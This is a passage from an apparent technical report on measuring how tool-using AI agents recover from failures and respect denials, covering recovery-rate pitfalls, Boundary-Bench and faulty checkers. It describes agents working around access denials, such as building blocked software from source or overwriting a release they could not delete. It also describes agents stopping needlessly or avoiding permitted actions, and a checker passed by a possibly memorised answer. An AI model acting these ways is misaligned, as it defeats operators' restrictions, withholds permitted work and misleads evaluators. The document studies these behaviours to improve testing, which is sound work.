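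Gupta's experiment also shows why tests should measure how often agents stop needlessly. When an agent tried to finish with steps outstanding, the harness could give it another turn, with either a neutral reminder or a list of the missing steps and some advice. GPT-4o mini fully succeeded in 142 of 216 runs with the reminder and 124 with the advice. In the 20 cases where it succeeded with the reminder but failed with the advice, it had met a rate limit of one or five seconds, and the advised agent reported that it couldn't finish even though its tools were still available. The advice ended "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete", which may be the reason, but Gupta could not isolate the cause. In a separate experiment, the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol did worse with advice in 17 paired comparisons and better in none.

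Token use is easiest to interpret alongside the success rate. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on customer-service tasks in which 40% of ordinary tool calls failed or returned bad data. The model's prompt also included recovery notes, which listed substitute tools and how often tasks had succeeded after each kind of error. In one test run, training and notes together raised token use from 70,000 to 117,000, but success rose from 21.6% to 43.8%, so tokens used per completed task fell by about 18%.

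### How the recovery rate misleads

*AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines the recovery rate over only the tasks in which a tool failed, so training can change both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose an agent attempts the same 100 tasks before and after training. Some errors are easy to recover from, such as a badly formatted date, and others are hard, such as a missing file with no obvious substitute.

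| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with no failed call | 40, all completed | 70, all completed |
| Tasks with an easy error | 40, of which 36 completed (90%) | 10, of which 9 completed (90%) |
| Tasks with a hard error | 20, of which 4 completed (20%) | 20, of which 6 completed (30%) |
| **Recovery rate** | 40 of 60 (67%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| **Task success** | 80% | 85% |

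The agent has stopped making most of its easy errors and handles hard ones better, but its recovery rate has fallen by 17 points. An agent can also raise its recovery rate by making more errors that are easy to fix. If the untrained agent wrote one bad date in each of its 40 error-free tasks and fixed it immediately, its recovery rate would rise from 67% to 80%, though it would complete the same number of tasks.

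Real models show a similar pattern. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected only 16.7% of its errors, while two less accurate models, GPT-3.5 and a Claude model, corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. These models were revising their own answers, not recovering from tool errors, but the likely explanation is the same, which is that the few errors an accurate model still makes are mostly hard ones.

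One remedy is to compare both agents on the same tasks. In the example, the untrained agent completed 40 of the 60 tasks in which it had a failed call, and the trained agent completed 45 of the same 60. The developer should also rerun the untrained agent on those tasks, because some of its failures were bad luck and its results will improve on a second attempt even without training. The score still combines avoiding errors with recovering from them. To measure recovery alone, the test has to cause the same failure for both agents.

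The recovery rate also needs a baseline without faults, because agents vary from run to run. In tests by Kraishan, a missing tool was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery, from a fault-free baseline of 63.3% to 39.9%.

### How many failures a test needs

Fission-GRPO's average gain in recovery was 5.7 percentage points. Suppose an untrained agent recovers in 20% of attempts with a failed call and the trained one in 25.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs roughly

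$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.351}{0.057^2} \approx 850$$

attempts with a failed call from each agent. If calls fail in 40% of tasks, that means about 2,100 tasks per agent. With only 100 failed attempts each, the trained agent would have to recover about 38% of the time for the test to have the same chance of detecting the improvement.

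The formula assumes the attempts are independent, but a developer learns less from ten attempts at one task than from one attempt at each of ten tasks. Gupta's 216 pairs for GPT-4o mini came from nine tasks in three closely related families. When Gupta treated the nine tasks as independent, the p-value for the harm from the advice was 0.016. With the tasks grouped by family, it was 0.25, the lowest possible for this kind of test with three groups.

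### Avoiding errors versus correcting them

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two for models that answer questions about images. They trained two Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to use a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image. They used GRPO and rewarded only the final answer. At 21 points during training, they tested each model with and without the tool.

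The difference between the model's accuracy with and without the tool is the *gain* minus the *harm*. The gain is the share of questions that the model gets right only with the tool, and the harm is the share it gets right only without it. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the tool corrects eight answers and spoils six, a net benefit of two. If training reduces the spoiled answers to one, the net benefit rises to seven, even though the tool still corrects only eight answers.

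During training, the harm from using the tool fell steadily in both models, while the gain levelled off in one and declined in the other. By the team's measure, the tool accounted for only 30% of the change in one model and 22% in the other. The rest also appeared when the models had no tool. Two more models trained without the tool reached almost the same tool-free accuracy, so most of the improvement had little to do with tool use.

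As the models improved, the questions they still got wrong without the tool became fewer and harder, which could have hidden progress. The team therefore also tracked the questions each model had failed at the start. Tool calls succeeded increasingly often on this fixed set, but hardly more often on the questions the models still got wrong without the tool. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 100 persistent failures in which one model hadn't used the tool, and judged that it should have used it in 82. In 52 of 99 other failures where it had used the tool, it had enlarged the wrong part of the picture.

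In this study, "harm" means a wrong answer, not an error message, and the results cover only one tool. Fission-GRPO showed the opposite pattern, and most of its improvement came from recovery. Since either result is possible, a developer has to measure both parts.

### When a benchmark rewards getting around a denial

A test can also count the wrong behaviour as success. One of the nine failures in *Bench2Robust* is an access error, HTTP 401 or 403. In some tasks, the original tool works again if the agent retries. In others, one route stays blocked and the agent has to switch to another tool. In a third group, no route works and the agent should stop. The underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping, so Chen and colleagues left those tasks out of their success scores.

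Success on tasks with an access error rose from 13.5% to 36.1% with training and notes. This is an improvement if the errors represent expired tokens, but if they represent denials, the agent may have learned to keep trying or to find another route to something it isn't allowed to do. Lian and colleagues point out that benchmarks of this kind reward an agent for working around an access error.

*Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) has a similar weakness. It uses a judge model to score "adaptivity", which is whether the agent acknowledged a failed call and then tried a sensible alternative, such as a different tool with a similar function. The score is meant to apply whatever the problem was, so an agent that was refused permission to delete a release could get credit for overwriting the release with an empty file.

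Scoring responses to faults and denials separately avoids rewarding an agent for working around denials. Suppose agent A tries another route after 90% of faults and 80% of denials, while agent B does so after 70% of faults and 5% of denials. With equal numbers of faults and denials, a benchmark that counts every switch as recovery gives A 85% and B 37.5%. Subtracting the rate after denials from the rate after faults gives A 10 points and B 65, which ranks B higher because it rarely tries to get around a denial. The developer should still report both rates, because the difference is zero both for an agent that always switches and for one that never does.

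### Boundary-Bench: working under restrictions

*Permission Denied* introduced Boundary-Bench in August 2026 to measure how security restrictions affect coding agents. The benchmark runs 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 at three levels of restriction. At the first level, the agent has full administrator rights and an open network. At the second, it works from an ordinary user account. The third also limits the network to 205 approved domains plus the agent's model provider, and makes most of the file system read-only.

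The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and harness, including Claude models in Claude Code, GPT-5.6 models in Codex and Grok 4.5 in Grok Build. Each combination attempted every task three times at every level, for a total of 9,612 attempts. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so the agents encountered them only as ordinary errors such as HTTP 403 or "Read-only file system".

Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more at the strictest level. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, while its cost rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell by 18.0 points, and its cost rose the least, by 16.0%. With three attempts per task, small differences between agents mean little.

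An agent can't be blamed for failing a task that the restrictions make impossible, so the researchers checked every task at the strictest level. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50 tasks, and the researchers wrote a permitted solution for another 32. The other seven were impossible because six required changes to protected parts of the system and one needed a file from a blocked site. Without these seven, the losses ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points instead of 7.1 to 18.3.

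The table shows how attempts at the 82 solvable tasks ended.

| Level | Success | Timeout | Wrong solution | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary account | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest level | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

About 59% of the additional failures were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions, so agents rarely gave up early. The success rate fell mostly on the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks whose original solution still worked, it fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%.

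Boundary-Bench measures how well agents perform under restrictions. It doesn't measure learning, because it doesn't compare an agent before and after training. It is also a poor measure of whether agents respect denials. The researchers read 200 attempts at two tasks at the strictest level and traced 97% of the extra cost to workarounds, such as building software from source when a download was blocked. The benchmark counts these workarounds as legitimate because the operating system allowed them. An organisation that had blocked the download because it didn't want the software at all would not consider building it from source legitimate.

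### Faulty checkers

Some agents in Boundary-Bench completed a task but were marked as failing. The task was to compile the database program SQLite and make it available as a command. At the strictest level, agents could build it only in their own workspace, but the checker looked only where an administrator would install it, so all 36 attempts failed. After the researchers fixed the checker to accept either location, 80.6% passed, compared with 97.2% of unrestricted attempts.

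The researchers repaired five checkers this way. Each repair let the checker accept an additional location, and none removed a requirement. The score on one other task rose from 0% to 19.4%, and three didn't change. The losses of 7.1 to 18.3 points were measured with the original checkers, so they are slightly too high.

Checkers can also pass attempts that should fail. The task that needed a file from a blocked site was to report the number of tokens in a dataset, and its checker looked only for the right number in the answer file. Thirteen attempts passed. In at least one of them, the agent had neither obtained the data nor counted anything, so the model may have memorised the answer. If training makes a model more likely to recall such answers, its score rises even if its use of tools hasn't improved.

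Gupta guarded against such mistakes by writing a second checker that shared no code with the first. Both checkers produced the expected result on 241 constructed cases, including malformed ones, and their results matched on all 1,879 known outcomes in the main experiment. But both checkers used the same saved records, so neither could detect an error in how the harness had collected them.

### A test plan for one trained agent

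After training the release agent on faults and denials, a developer compares it with the untrained version in the same harness, with the same tools and limits. The harness can greatly affect the results. In *Permission Denied*, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 71.9% of the unrestricted tasks in Codex and 34.5% in Grok Build. Some harnesses also retry failed calls themselves. *Same Error, Different Recovery* mentions a plugin for Google's agent kit that retries up to three times, which would hide part of the difference between the two agents.

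| Test | Set-up | Evidence of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | New tasks, no injected failures | Fewer failed calls, with success and cost no worse |
| Familiar faults | New tasks, error types from training | More tasks completed after the same fault |
| New faults | Services and error types left out of training | A gain here too, even if smaller |
| Matched faults and denials | Same request and tools, different reason for the failure | Another route after the fault, a stop and a report after the denial |
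| Permitted actions | Actions that resemble denied ones but are allowed | The agent still carries them out |
| False signals | Misleading successes, timeouts and denials, mixed with accurate ones | The agent checks doubtful results without distrusting everything |

Testing on new tasks is essential because an agent can learn to repair old failures without improving on anything else, as happened with many stored lessons. Chen and colleagues trained their agent only on retail tasks. Without the recovery notes, it gained 6.3 points on new retail tasks with failing tools, 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points (three of 200 tasks) on a general test of tool use.

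The matched pairs should differ only in the reason for the failure. The timeouts and permission errors in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* would make a poor pair, since an agent might treat them differently only because timeouts can be temporary. A fair pair uses a lasting fault and a lasting denial, with a second tool that would work in both cases. The request should include other work that the denial doesn't cover, so the test shows whether the agent finishes it.

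The false signals should include a success code for a change that never happened, a timeout after an action that took effect, and a false denial. *Bench2Robust* doesn't cover the timeout case, because a call that returns an explicit error never takes effect there, so a retry can't place an order twice. After a false denial, the agent should still stop and report it. Permitted actions need a separate test, because an agent can score perfectly on denials by avoiding whole categories of action. Yu's trained agent similarly almost stopped making permitted transfers.

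If the trained agent also has a memory or extra instructions, the developer should test both the trained and untrained agents with and without them. In Chen and colleagues' tests on new retail tasks, the notes alone raised success from 20.1% to 36.9%, training alone raised it to 26.4%, and the two together raised it to 40.8%. Comparing only the untrained agent without notes and the trained agent with notes would have attributed the full 20.7-point gain to training, which added 6.3 points without the notes and 3.9 with them. They trained each model only once, so part of the gain from training could be due to chance. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the results vary.

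If the expected gain is small, the fault tests need about 850 failures per agent, as calculated above. Giving both agents the same failures and comparing the results in pairs usually reduces that number. Denial tests also need many cases, because an agent that produces no forbidden effect in 300 independent denials could still have a true rate of about 1%.

Crashed runs and other unknown outcomes belong in the results. Gupta calculated each difference twice, first counting every unknown outcome in favour of the advice and then counting them all against it. For GPT-4.1, the measured benefit of 1.06 points became a range from −4.63 to +11.11, which is too wide to show whether the advice helped.

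Before running these tests, the developer should write down which results would count against the training. One such result should be a rise in forbidden effects after denials, even if the agent also completes more tasks.
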